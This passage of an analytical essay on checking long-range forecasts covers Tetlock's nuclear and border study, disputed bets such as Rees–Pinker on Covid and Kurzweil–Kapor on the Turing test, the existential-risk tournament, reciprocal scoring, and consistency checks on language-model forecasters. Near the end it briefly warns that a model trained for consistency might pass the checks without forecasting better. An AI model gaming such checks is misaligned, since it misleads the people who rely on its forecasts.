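A departure from the formula is not always an error, because risk can change over time. A country with a half-built enrichment plant may pose almost no risk for five years and a large one after that. Tetlock and colleagues raise the possibility that the risk of border disputes also changes, but they suspect that it did not between 1997 and 2022. Forecasters can prevent this ambiguity by recording whether they expect the risk to rise, fall or stay level.

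### Disputed outcomes and near misses

The clairvoyance test checks whether a question is clear. A question passes if a clairvoyant who knows every future fact could answer it without asking what it means. The decision analyst Ronald Howard described this as the "clarity test" in *Decision Analysis* (1988). Its purpose is to make sure "we know what we are talking about".

Some of Tetlock's questions fail the clairvoyance test. India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 without declaring itself a nuclear power, so a clairvoyant might ask what kind of statement would count as a declaration. Tetlock and colleagues also counted the Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests of May 1998 as falling within ten years of the 1988 forecasts, but they date those forecasts only by year. A ten-year forecast made in March 1988 would have expired two months before the tests. Excluding India and Pakistan from that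 round would reduce the number of ten-year nuclear events from four to two. Tetlock and colleagues also list a secession from Ethiopia among the border changes after 1997 without saying which territory seceded, although Eritrea had become independent in 1993.

They dealt with some disputes by scoring the forecasts again with the other outcome:

- Treating India as a declared nuclear power from 1988 to 1993 left the five-year scores at 0.02 for experts and 0.03 for the others.
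- Treating the border between Ethiopia and Eritrea as unchanged made almost no difference.
- Treating the border between China and India as changed worsened the 25-year border scores from 0.15 to 0.17, for experts and others alike.

None of these changes reversed a result. Publishing both scores is sensible when an outcome is disputed, because readers who disagree with the judge can see how much the disagreement matters.

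Tetlock and colleagues also scored the forecasts against outcomes that did not happen but might have. Everyone agrees on what actually happened in these cases, and the purpose is to see how much luck affected the scores. They considered Iran the one country whose nuclear status could plausibly have gone the other way. The experts had put the probability of an Iranian bomb within 25 years at 52% on average, and the others had put it at 46%. The experts therefore did worse on this question, with an average Brier score that works out at about 0.33, against 0.27 for the others. If Iran had declared a bomb, the experts would have scored about 0.29 and the others about 0.35.

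If Iran had acquired nuclear weapons, the experts' advantage across all the nuclear questions would have risen slightly, from 0.40 to 0.43. (The advantage is the average gap between the groups divided by how much the gap varies from question to question.) If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had then acquired them too, the advantage would have fallen only to 0.36. In their later reply, Tetlock and colleagues write that a chain reaction "in the Arab world and beyond" would make the advantage vanish fast, but their own re-scoring supports that only if the bomb had spread well beyond those four countries. Re-scoring the border questions as if Quebec, Scotland and Kurdistan had seceded, one at a time, raised the scores a little but still left no significant gap between experts and others.

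Poast objects to the form of the questions because, he argues, a good theory predicts that something will happen under certain conditions, and a yes-or-no answer leaves those conditions out. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer forecast that Europe would return to large-scale war, but a footnote made this conditional on the end of NATO. NATO expanded instead, and Poast considers the forecast quite accurate. That seems too generous, because if the condition never arose, the forecast was never tested, and a judge should annul it. But the example shows why the question should include the condition, because anyone who recorded Mearsheimer's main claim without the footnote would mark him wrong.

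### The forecasts that come due in 2047 and 2097

The question about nuclear war is still open at its two longest horizons. On average, the nuclear experts put the probability of war at 5% over the first ten years and 11% over 25 years, while the other forecasters put it at 13% and 18%. Because no war occurred, the experts have the better Brier scores so far, about 0.01 against 0.06. If there had been a war by 2007, the experts would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73.

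The peaceful outcome is weak evidence of how large the danger was. If the true risk had been 5% a year, the world would still have had a 28% chance of getting through 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for such catastrophes because it heavily penalizes forecasters who dismiss a disaster that then occurs. The penalty is fair only if the scale lets forecasters record how unlikely they thought the disaster was.

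The groups' forecasts for the century to 2097 nearly agree, at 40% for the experts and 42% for the others, so knowing which group did better up to 2022 doesn't help in choosing between them. The experts' figures look more consistent. A 5% risk per decade compounds to 40% over a century, while 13% per decade compounds to 75%, far above the 42% the others gave. But averaging can make a group's members look less consistent than they are. If half of a group gave 0% for the first decade and half gave 26%, the average would be 13%, but compounding each person's figure separately would give an average of only 48% after a century.

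Checking whether such forecasts are consistent requires the individual answers. Tetlock and colleagues also used those answers to test a method of combining forecasts that one of them published in 2022, long after the forecasters had finished. At 25 years, a plain average did slightly better than that method. Other researchers can get the data on request, but that arrangement will probably lapse well before 2097.

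## Bets and questions that proved hard to settle

Tetlock and colleagues could score a disputed border both ways and publish both results, but a bet needs one winner, so somebody has to settle the dispute. Many of the longest public bets are on Long Bets, a website opened in 2002 by the Long Now Foundation, an American non-profit that promotes long-term thinking. Two people stake equal sums, each writes an argument, and all the money goes to a charity of the winner's choice. The foundation decides who won unless both bettors are alive and agree. According to the foundation's *How Warren Buffett won his multi-million dollar long bet*, its co-founder Stewart Brand had first proposed a cruder rule, under which a bettor would win by default if only that person could be found at the end, so a forecaster could have won by living longer.

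### A million casualties from "bioerror"

In 2017 the psychologist Steven Pinker bet against the astronomer Martin Rees's prediction that a single case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020. The stake was $400. Ostertag's *All We Have Is Each Other* reproduces the detailed terms, which defined bioerror as an accident with the same effect as a terror attack. The casualty figures would come from whichever of the World Health Organization (WHO), the US Centers for Disease Control or "BPHS" (apparently a British health body) gave the highest number. Rees did not name anyone to decide what had caused the casualties.

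Covid-19 easily passed the threshold, with about 1.4 million confirmed deaths in the second half of 2020 alone. But the bet excluded natural pandemics, and nobody could establish whether the virus had come from an animal or from a laboratory in Wuhan. When the bet came due in January 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin, which would have made Pinker the winner. Rees and Pinker agreed that a leak of an altered virus was still possible and postponed the decision, according to *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), an article written on behalf of both men. By June they thought the bet might never be settled.

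In *The inside story of my Covid bio bet*, Pinker (2024) explains that he and Rees had seen no need for rigorous criteria because neither had expected events to be so "causally ambiguous". They eventually borrowed a criterion and a deadline from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Ridley (2024), in *Wuhan wager*, dates this agreement to 2022. Rees would win if two of 11 named public health agencies stated by the end of 2024 that a laboratory leak was more likely than not.

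Shortly before the deadline, Ridley, a science writer who thinks a lab leak probable, reviewed the eleven health agencies on the list. The US, European, Canadian, Korean, Japanese, Singaporean, Hong Kong and German agencies had taken no position. He saw no prospect that the Chinese agency or the WHO would blame a laboratory. The eleventh, Public Health England, had ceased to exist in 2021, before Rees and Pinker adopted the list. Pinker won under the rule they had agreed, and Tamay's *Health agencies claim COVID lab origin*, the Metaculus question that matches their criterion, resolved No on 2 January 2025.

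Yet Pinker had told Ridley that he would now put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6, and Rees also thought the odds had shifted toward a leak. Pinker won because official bodies said nothing about a claim he considered more likely true than false. He accepts that winning the bet does not answer the scientific question.

The outcome also depended on the choice of judge. Metaculus' *By 2025, will a majority of US Intelligence Community organizations support* (2021) asked whether most American intelligence bodies would favour a laboratory leak over a natural origin. It also resolved No. However, a congressional subcommittee concluded that a laboratory accident was the most likely origin, according to The Spectator's *Wuhan wager*, the American version of Ridley's article. In late January 2025, a few weeks after the deadline, the CIA called a leak "more likely", the German broadcaster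 DW reported. The WHO's scientific advisory group leaned the other way in June 2025. In *COVID's origins*, 23 of the group's 27 original members write that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin.

The 2022 agreement was also weak because it counted silence as a win for Pinker, although a health agency may stay silent for diplomatic reasons or because nobody has asked it to investigate. A fairer rule would have given Rees the win if two agencies favoured a laboratory origin, given Pinker the win if two favoured an animal origin, and annulled the bet otherwise. By Ridley's account of the 11 agencies, this rule would have annulled the bet.

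### Bets that settled cleanly

The investor Warren Buffett's much larger bet with the firm Protégé Partners caused no such trouble. He predicted that, from the start of 2008 to the end of 2017, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would beat a portfolio of hedge-fund investments chosen by Protégé, after all fees. The Long Now Foundation's *Warren Buffett wins million dollar long bet* reports that the index fund returned 7.1% a year and Protégé's choices 2.2%. A girls' charity in Omaha received $2.2 million.

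Even this record has flaws. Gwern, in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, quotes Buffett's figure of 85.4% for the index's total gain over the nine years to early 2017. That is 7.1% a year, so the foundation's figures for the decade seem to leave out its last year. Outsiders can't check Protégé's side at all, because the names of the five funds never became public. Buffett saw the funds' annual audits, according to his letter to shareholders, reprinted by Hedge Fund Alpha. One of the five closed in 2017, and Buffett averaged its results over nine years. The winning margin was so wide that these flaws didn't matter, but any of them could have caused a dispute in a closer bet.

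The web developer Jeremy Keith predicted in 2011 that the web address of his own prediction would stop working within eleven years, as the Long Now Foundation's *A long bet on link rot is resolved* recounts. The bet's terms, given in *A long bet pays off*, let anyone check the result. Keith would lose if the address returned a page containing a specified sentence between 00:01 and 23:59 UTC on 22 February 2022, even through an automatic redirect to another address. The page appeared, and Keith lost.

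According to the Long Now Foundation's *12 long bets and predictions about 02020* (2020), the science writer John Horgan bet the physicist Michio Kaku in 2002 that by 2020 nobody would have won a Nobel Prize for string theory or any other theory unifying the forces of nature. Horgan won, and the result relied on an institution's judgement. The Nobel committee considers candidates for the physics prize every year, whereas no health agency had to consider the origin of Covid. The committee's failure to reward string theory by 2020 doesn't establish that the theory is false.

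A newer bet resembles the Rees–Pinker agreement. Particle.news' *Avi Loeb Accepts Michael Shermer's $1,000 Long Bets Challenge on Alien Confirmation* reports that at least two of three American scientific bodies, including NASA, must affirm the discovery of alien life or intelligence by the end of 2030. Silence would be better evidence that nothing was found than it is in the Rees–Pinker bet, because a scientific body that believed it had found aliens would be unlikely to keep quiet.

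### What the stakes reveal about confidence

Long Bets requires even odds, so a bet does not record whether the bettor thought the event 55% or 99% likely. Rees also hoped to lose, and may have bet partly as a warning.

The time for which the money is tied up makes the stakes still harder to interpret. Gwern assumed that the site's fund would earn 3% a year and that the same money would earn 7% in the stock market. A bettor who wants to give as much as possible to charity should then bet only if

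2 × p × 1.03ᵗ > 1.07ᵗ

where p is the probability of winning and t the number of years. The 2 appears because the winner's charity receives both stakes. A four-year bet makes sense above a probability of 58%, a ten-year bet above 73% and an 18-year bet above 99%. For anything much longer, even certainty is not enough. People who make a 27-year bet must therefore have some other motive, such as publicity, and their stakes say little about how confident they are.

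In 2017 Gwern counted only 29 bets on Long Bets, alongside about 207 predictions that nobody had bet against, many of them too vague to judge. In *Long Bets by Confidence Level*, a commenter who seems to work on the site points out that its longest bet runs from 2002 to 2150. The bettors will be dead by then, and the commenter argues that the site is valuable because it keeps a clear record and provides a judge.

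### The Turing test by 2029

The first bet on the site has much more elaborate rules. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, with total stakes of $20,000. In the test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges exchange text messages with people and a computer, without seeing them, and try to work out which is the computer. Turing left out important details, such as how long the conversations should last. Kurzweil supplied them, in consultation with Kapor, in *A wager on the Turing test* (2002).

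In each trial, three judges interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece, or 24 hours in all. Each judge labels every candidate human or machine and ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer must meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges label it human.
- Its median rank equals or exceeds the median rank of at least two of the three people.

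The second condition is harder to meet than it looks. If a computer imitated people so well that the judges could only rank the candidates at random, it would still fail this condition in 44% of trials by chance, and so would a real person in its place.

The number of attempts therefore matters, but the rules leave it partly open. A session has at least three trials, and it's unclear whether the computer must pass one, most or all of them. If it had a 50% chance of passing each trial, it would have an 88% chance of passing at least one out of three but a 13% chance of passing all three. Kurzweil may also call for extra sessions before the final one in 2029 if he finds the money for them.

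A committee of three will fill in such details. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or send someone, and those two choose a third. If either bettor is unavailable, the foundation appoints a person who best represents the views in his original essay. The bettors can change the rules by agreement. If one of them is unavailable, the committee can change the rules, but only if they turn out to be inconsistent, unfair, infeasible or contrary to Turing's intention of detecting human-level intelligence.

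The committee may need that power to deal with the definition of a human, which applies to both the judges and the people they interview. It excludes anyone whose intelligence has been enhanced by machine intelligence, even through an external computer. In 2002 this probably made readers think of brain implants and science fiction. Read literally today, it might exclude anyone who works with an AI assistant, which by 2029 could include most of the people qualified to judge.

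The bet's detailed rules have already prevented one false settlement. In 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test by fooling 33% of judges in five-minute conversations, above the organisers' threshold of 30%. The Daily Dot asked whether Kapor now owed Kurzweil the money. Kurzweil, who would have won the bet, rejected the claim. *Ray Kurzweil and others say Turing test not passed* reports that one of his objections was that the program posed as a 13-year-old writing in a second language, which excused its mistakes. Under the bet's rules, the program would have had to keep up that persona for two hours with each judge.

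Kapor and Kurzweil's bet on the Turing Test is still open. Barnett (2020) put the question to Metaculus's members in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and they gave Kurzweil an 85% chance in October 2025. In *AGI When?*, a discussion on the prediction-market site Manifold, a commenter argues that nobody will train an AI system to lie as much as the test demands, so Kurzweil should lose under the bet's literal terms. That seems too strong, because Kurzweil needs only one system to pass, and somebody could train one for the test. He could hardly object to the requirement to lie either, since he accepts in his own argument for the bet that a machine would have to invent a human past (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*).

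### An Atari game and a lapsed prize

Since 2020 Metaculus has asked when somebody will publicly announce the first "weakly general" AI system. A single system must be able to do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots;
- score at least 90% on a demanding set of Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to;
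- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages and having trained on fewer than ten past papers;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen, and explore all 24 of its rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

Many people consider the first three conditions met or nearly met. OpenAI reported in 2023 that its GPT-4 model scored at about the 89th percentile on the mathematics section. A strict judge could still object that outsiders cannot confirm that a model stayed within the limit on past papers, because developers rarely publish their training data.

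The Atari game, first released in 1984, has been the main obstacle. Researchers had built programs that explored it thoroughly, but these had practised for far more than 100 hours and could not sit the exam. General-purpose language models could, but their developers had little reason to teach them an old game under those conditions. In October 2026 Metaculus still listed the question as open, with a median forecast of September 2027 from about 1,800 forecasters.

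There is a case for keeping the game, even though the question may seem to have stopped measuring what its author cared about. Exploring an unfamiliar world with little practice is a different ability from answering exam questions, and a person who called a system general in 2020 may well have meant to include that ability. If the judges dropped each test that language models did poorly on, they would end up defining general intelligence as whatever language models do well. But under the question's terms, a system that fails the game counts the same as one that nobody has tried on it.

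The problem also affects other questions, such as the Metaculus question on how many months will pass between weakly general AI and superintelligence. The median answer in October 2026 was 28 months. If the game delays the date for weakly general AI by a year, the measured gap will shrink by a year, even if superintelligence arrives at the same time.

A question about the Loebner Prize itself failed for a simpler reason. The contest last ran in 2019. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) opened two years later and attracted five forecasters, whose median was July 2031. They could choose a date up to 2100 or "later", but could not predict that the contest would end without awarding the medal. Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous in March 2025, presumably because nobody was left to award the medal. The weakly general question avoids this problem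 by asking for a test "of the type" that would win, though somebody must now decide what a defunct contest would have required.

### Fixing the test or fixing the judge

Someone who writes a long-range question can specify the test now, as Keith did for his web address, or name a judge who will apply a looser description later. In their 2022 agreement, Rees and Pinker named the health agencies as judges and left it entirely to them to decide what evidence to use.

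A fixed test lets people who distrust each other reach the same verdict, and lets forecasters know exactly what they are forecasting. But its author has to guess which observations will still represent the idea decades later, and may guess badly. Developers may train a system to pass the test without the broader ability it was meant to detect, or they may ignore the test, as with the Atari game. Someone also has to carry out the test. Kurzweil and Kapor arranged for the foundation to hold a final session in 2029, while the Metaculus question depends on a developer or researcher being interested enough to run the test.

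A judge can deal with events that nobody foresaw, and can ask what the forecaster meant. But the judge may no longer exist, or may not want to rule. Judges also have loyalties that can affect their rulings. John Ratcliffe, who headed the CIA when it released its assessment, had earlier called a laboratory leak the only explanation with credible support. That doesn't make the assessment wrong, but if such a body settled a bet, the result might depend as much on an election as on evidence about the virus. If a judge is unpredictable, forecasters must predict how the judge will rule as well as what will happen.

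The effect on the recorded probability can be large. Let q be the probability that a claim is true, s the probability that the judge will confirm it if it is true, and f the probability that the judge will confirm it if it is false. Then

probability of resolving Yes = q × s + (1 − q) × f

Someone who shared Pinker's 60% for a laboratory leak might have thought there was a 5% chance that two health agencies would endorse that explanation if it was true, and a 1% chance if it was false. Their forecast for the Metaculus question should then be 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.01, or 3.4%. An archive that filed this number under "laboratory origin of Covid" would make them look almost certain that no leak had occurred. The record should therefore contain both numbers, 60% for the claim and 3.4% for the ruling. The same arithmetic applies to a fixed test that might never be run.

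Kurzweil and Kapor combined a test with judges. They fixed the interviews and the pass marks, named a committee, gave the foundation power to fill empty seats and limited the grounds for changing the rules. This seems better than using a test or judges alone, but "unfair" is a broad ground for changing the rules, and because each bettor has a representative on the committee, the third member may end up deciding whenever those two disagree.

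Bettors could narrow that discretion by writing down a few hard cases in advance, with the ruling they would want in each. Rees and Pinker might have considered a pandemic that began in a city with a virus laboratory and whose cause nobody could prove. In 2017 neither knew whom the ruling would favor, so they would probably have found it easier to agree on one then.

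## Forecasts to 2100 and ways to test them before the date

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 until then, but people who want to act on it need to know much sooner whether to trust it. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, partly to look for early signs that a forecast is reliable. It collected forecasts from 169 people about nuclear war, pandemics, AI and other threats. Some of the forecasts were for 2024 and others for 2100.

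### The tournament

Eighty of the participants were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, mostly on questions that resolved within two years. The other 89 were experts, typically from universities, laboratories and think tanks. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the forecasts to estimate the dangers of faster research, describes the tournament's stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters then discussed theirs with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and all could revise them. The organisers next merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for further discussion. Finally, every group saw what the others had written.

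One question was how likely a genetically engineered pathogen was to kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. The superforecasters' median was 0.25% by 2030, 1.5% by 2050 and 4% by 2100. The experts' medians were 1.22%, 8% and 10.25%, though only 14 of them specialised in biosecurity. The threshold and the dates are clear, but a judge would also have to establish that the pathogen was engineered. Rees and Pinker never obtained that kind of fact.

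The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median estimate of the chance that it causes extinction was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Few people changed their minds, despite months of discussion and prizes for persuasive arguments. The experts were an unusual sample, since about 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about such risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

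### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

The institute offered prizes for accuracy on the questions due in 2024 and 2030, but it could not do the same for 2100. Extinction forecasts are also a problem because nobody would be left to score them if extinction happened. A participant who cared only about the eventual score should therefore give extinction a probability of zero, whatever they believed.

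For some questions, participants also predicted what the other participants would say, and the organisers rewarded them for getting close. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, set out the method:

1. The organiser recruits people with good forecasting records and divides them into two groups that work separately.
2. Everyone answers the same question, such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century.
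3. The organiser finds the median answer in each group.
4. Each person receives a prize that grows as the squared distance between their answer and the other group's median shrinks.

The organiser can pay the prizes as soon as the answers are in, but forecasters might all settle on an answer that takes little effort. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win only if they all give the same number. They can say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Whichever of these answers all three give, none of them can gain by switching alone. Only 500 million is stable if we assume that Anna always does the work, that Bob and Charlie know somebody does, and that everyone expects careful work to lead to the same number.

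That last assumption is doubtful for the questions that matter most. After months of work, the tournament's two groups still gave estimates of the risk of extinction from AI that differed by a factor of eight.

Critics can also object that the method rewards agreement, whether or not the group is right. The model that Karger and colleagues use makes it possible to calculate the effect. If a forecaster gives weight α to being right and weight π to the prize, their best answer is

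(α × own estimate + π × expected average of the others) / (α + π)

Suppose someone believes a risk is 10% but expects the others to say 2%. With α = 1 and π = 3, they should answer 4%. If π rises to 9, they should answer 2.8%, so a larger prize moves them further from what they believe.

Karger and colleagues reply that a forecaster has little reason to expect bias from people with excellent records. They also consider a forecaster who finds an obscure but important article. If each of 50 people in the other group has an independent 10% chance of finding it too, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%, so the forecaster should use it. Independence is a strong assumption, though, especially for AI forecasters, because 50 copies of one model would probably all miss the same article.

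The method won't detect a mistake that everyone makes. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages and about one in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw different examples. Someone who knew how people react to each format could have predicted both medians without knowing anything about extinction.

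The tournament avoided part of the problem by asking participants for their own probabilities separately from their predictions of other people's, so nobody had to misstate their beliefs to win the prize. But the prize rewarded knowledge of the other participants, and only indirectly encouraged people to think hard about the risk itself.

Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online in June 2021, who answered ten questions about the end of that month, on subjects such as Covid cases and oil prices. One group competed for prizes for accurate forecasts, and another for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A third entered a lottery in which their answers did not affect their chances. The first two groups had almost identical median errors, and both did better than the third. On a second measure, which used the whole range of values each person considered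 possible, the second group did slightly worse than the first.

This is good evidence that predicting a panel's answers can motivate people as well as predicting real events does. It is weaker evidence for forecasts to 2100, because the superforecasters on the panel were competing to be accurate about events less than four weeks away, which tied their answers closely to the truth. A later paper by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, acknowledges that the gains in knowledge may not extend beyond one to five years. Lehmann (2024), who reviewed these methods, wants more experiments but notes that most of the methods are too complex to explain easily to participants.

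In the tournament, the people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk. That may be a sign of good judgement, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that those most worried about AI overestimated other people's forecasts. If people tend to assume that others think as they do, anyone whose views are far from the majority's will predict the majority's forecasts badly, even if they turn out to be right.

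### The questions resolved by mid-2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the scores. Both groups had badly underestimated progress in AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
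|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Early scoring of forecasts about when something will happen tends to make forecasters look too cautious, because these questions resolve early only if progress is fast. In the Olympiad question, participants forecast the year of the first gold medal. If AI had progressed more slowly than they expected, the question would still have been open in 2025 and missing from the results.

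The forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts were closer on AI and the superforecasters on climate technology, so it is hard to say that either group was generally better at judging new technology.

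Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

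The institute also found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their estimates of any of the long-term risks to 2100. The results therefore gave no reason to prefer either the experts' 6% estimate of extinction risk or the superforecasters' 1%.

One reason may be that the two sides expected much the same events in the short run. Karger and Rosenberg's paper reports that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. If two people give an event the same probability, its outcome can't favour either of them, however much they disagree about 2100.

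More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. These figures depend partly on how the forecasters expected Bostrom to judge, just as a forecast of the health agencies' ruling on Covid depends partly on expectations about the agencies.

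### Catching contradictions

An AI forecaster can answer thousands of related questions in an afternoon, so another practical early test is to check whether its answers are consistent. For example, if it gives 60% to the claim that fusion will supply at least 1% of the world's electricity in 2060 and 55% to the claim that it won't, the two probabilities add up to 115% when they should add up to 100%.

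Now suppose the forecaster will trade at the prices its probabilities imply. It pays a trader $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if the fusion claim is true, and $0.55 for a ticket worth $1 if it is false. The trader receives $1.15 and will owe exactly $1 in 2060, whatever happens to fusion. The forecaster has lost 15 cents, and everyone can see this today. (If the probabilities had summed to 0.85, the trader would have bought both tickets instead.)

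Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into a score. They imagine a market that adjusts its prices as the trader trades, and calculate the largest profit the trader can guarantee. If the forecaster gives p to a claim and q to its opposite, that profit is

V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

For 0.60 and 0.55, V is about 0.023, more than twice the 0.01 at which Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed. The same error in the total produces a higher V when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Answers of 0.50 and 0.60 miss the correct total of 1 by 0.10, as do answers of 0.89 and 0.01, but V is 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second. This sensitivity is useful for forecasts of disasters, where the difference between 1% and 11% matters a great deal.

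They used ten kinds of check. For example, the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B if A happens, should equal the probability of both. Another kind applies when one claim implies another. An event that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050, so the later date can't have a lower probability. People make such mistakes too, and one participant in the 2022 tournament recalled seeing the mistake about dates.

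Paleka and colleagues ran the checks on language models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and compared the results with the models' Brier scores on questions that had since resolved. More consistent forecasters were generally more accurate. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.62 or 0.85 on questions from forecasting websites, depending on how they measured inconsistency, and 0.49 or 0.66 on questions generated from news articles. The check on A, B and both together tracked accuracy most closely, with a correlation as high as 0.92. The check on a claim and its opposite was unreliable. On the news questions, forecasters that contradicted themselves more were, if anything, slightly more accurate.

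Part of the overall correlation arises because more capable models tend to be better at everything. Their error rates on MMLU, which does not test forecasting, also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets of questions. Consistency adds some information beyond general ability, but it is hard to say how much from only about a dozen forecasters, many of them the same model with different instructions.

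The group also wrote 3,000 checks based on 900 machine-generated questions that resolve by 2028. A developer can use the checks now to look for contradictions between forecasts. If somebody saves the forecast probabilities, the outcomes will show whether consistency still correlates with accuracy over several years.

Paleka and colleagues tested whether removing the contradictions also made forecasts better. Without retraining GPT-4o-mini, they asked it related questions and replaced its answers with the nearest consistent ones under their score. In the fusion example, 60% and 55% would become 52.6% and 47.4%. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the kinds of check used to adjust them, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. That isn't surprising, since the adjustment adds no information about the events being forecast. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything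 would pass several of the checks. Paleka and colleagues leave training for consistency to future work, and warn that a model might learn to pass the checks without forecasting any better.

### Does accuracy fall with distance?

If forecasts became less accurate at a steady rate, results over one, three and five years might suggest what to expect over 50. Two public websites, Metaculus and PredictionBook, have records long enough to try this.

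Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, analysed about 47,500 forecasts from PredictionBook. The average Brier score was 0.162 for forecasts made less than a year ahead and 0.140 for those made more than five years ahead, so the longer forecasts look more accurate. On Metaculus the longer forecasts look less accurate, with scores rising from 0.151 at under a year to 0.169 at the longest horizons. *Range and Forecasting Accuracy* (niplav, 2022) reports correlations between horizon and error of only 0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook.

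These comparisons mislead because people ask different questions about the near and distant future. Suppose a website has one easy question, opened five years before it resolves, and one hard question, opened one year before. The Brier score on the easy question improves from 0.06 at five years to 0.02 in the last month, and the score on the hard one improves from 0.24 at one year to 0.20 in the last month. The average is 0.06 at five years, when only the easy question is open, and 0.11 in the last month, so accuracy seems to get worse as the date approaches even though it improved on both questions.

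On both sites, niplav found that earlier forecasts were generally less accurate than later ones on the same question. Tetlock's 25-year study, which asked about the same countries at each horizon, also found that error grew as the horizon lengthened. But niplav's estimates of when forecasts become no better than guessing ranged from less than a day to more than 10²⁰ years. They varied with the site, the way of grouping the forecasts and the curve fitted to the data, so nobody could sensibly extend such curves to 2076.

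Rethink Priorities found that events happened less often than people predicted, and that the gap was larger at longer horizons. It tried to correct PredictionBook forecasts made more than five years ahead by multiplying each probability by about 0.86 and subtracting 0.11. This changes a forecast of 50% to 32%, which may be an improvement, but it changes 10% to −2%, so a correction learned from everyday questions can't simply be applied to small risks of catastrophe.

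### Using early results to judge a 50-year forecast

Suppose in 2026 an AI system gives a 20% chance to some catastrophe by 2076. Consistency checks can show immediately whether that figure conflicts with the system's other answers, but a system whose answers all fit a 2% chance would pass too. Its predictions of other forecasters' answers can show whether it has an accurate picture of what informed people currently believe. Its scores on questions due in 2028 or 2031 can expose overconfidence or a poor grasp of the subject, and low scores would give readers a reason to discount the 20%. Good scores are harder to interpret because the tournament showed no link between near-term accuracy and views about 2100.

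Early results are more informative if the forecaster says beforehand how each one should change the long-range forecast. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute worked with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds.

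The AI system could likewise record conditional forecasts. It might give a 40% chance that a warning sign appears by 2031, and put the risk of catastrophe at 35% if the sign appears and 10% if it doesn't. These figures fit its overall forecast, because 0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × 10% = 20%. A reader in 2031 would then know which figure applies. If the sign had not appeared and a successor system still forecast a 20% risk, its developer would have to point to other evidence for the higher figure.

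## Registering a study before its results are known

If a developer records in 2026 how a warning sign in 2031 should change a forecast, they can't decide afterwards what the sign meant. Scientists make a similar commitment when they preregister a study by publishing a dated record of their hypotheses and planned analysis before they know the results. Medical researchers have done this on a large scale since the early 2000s, and psychologists since about 2012. Evidence from both fields shows how closely researchers follow the plans they file and whether anyone checks.

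### What researchers file and who can change it

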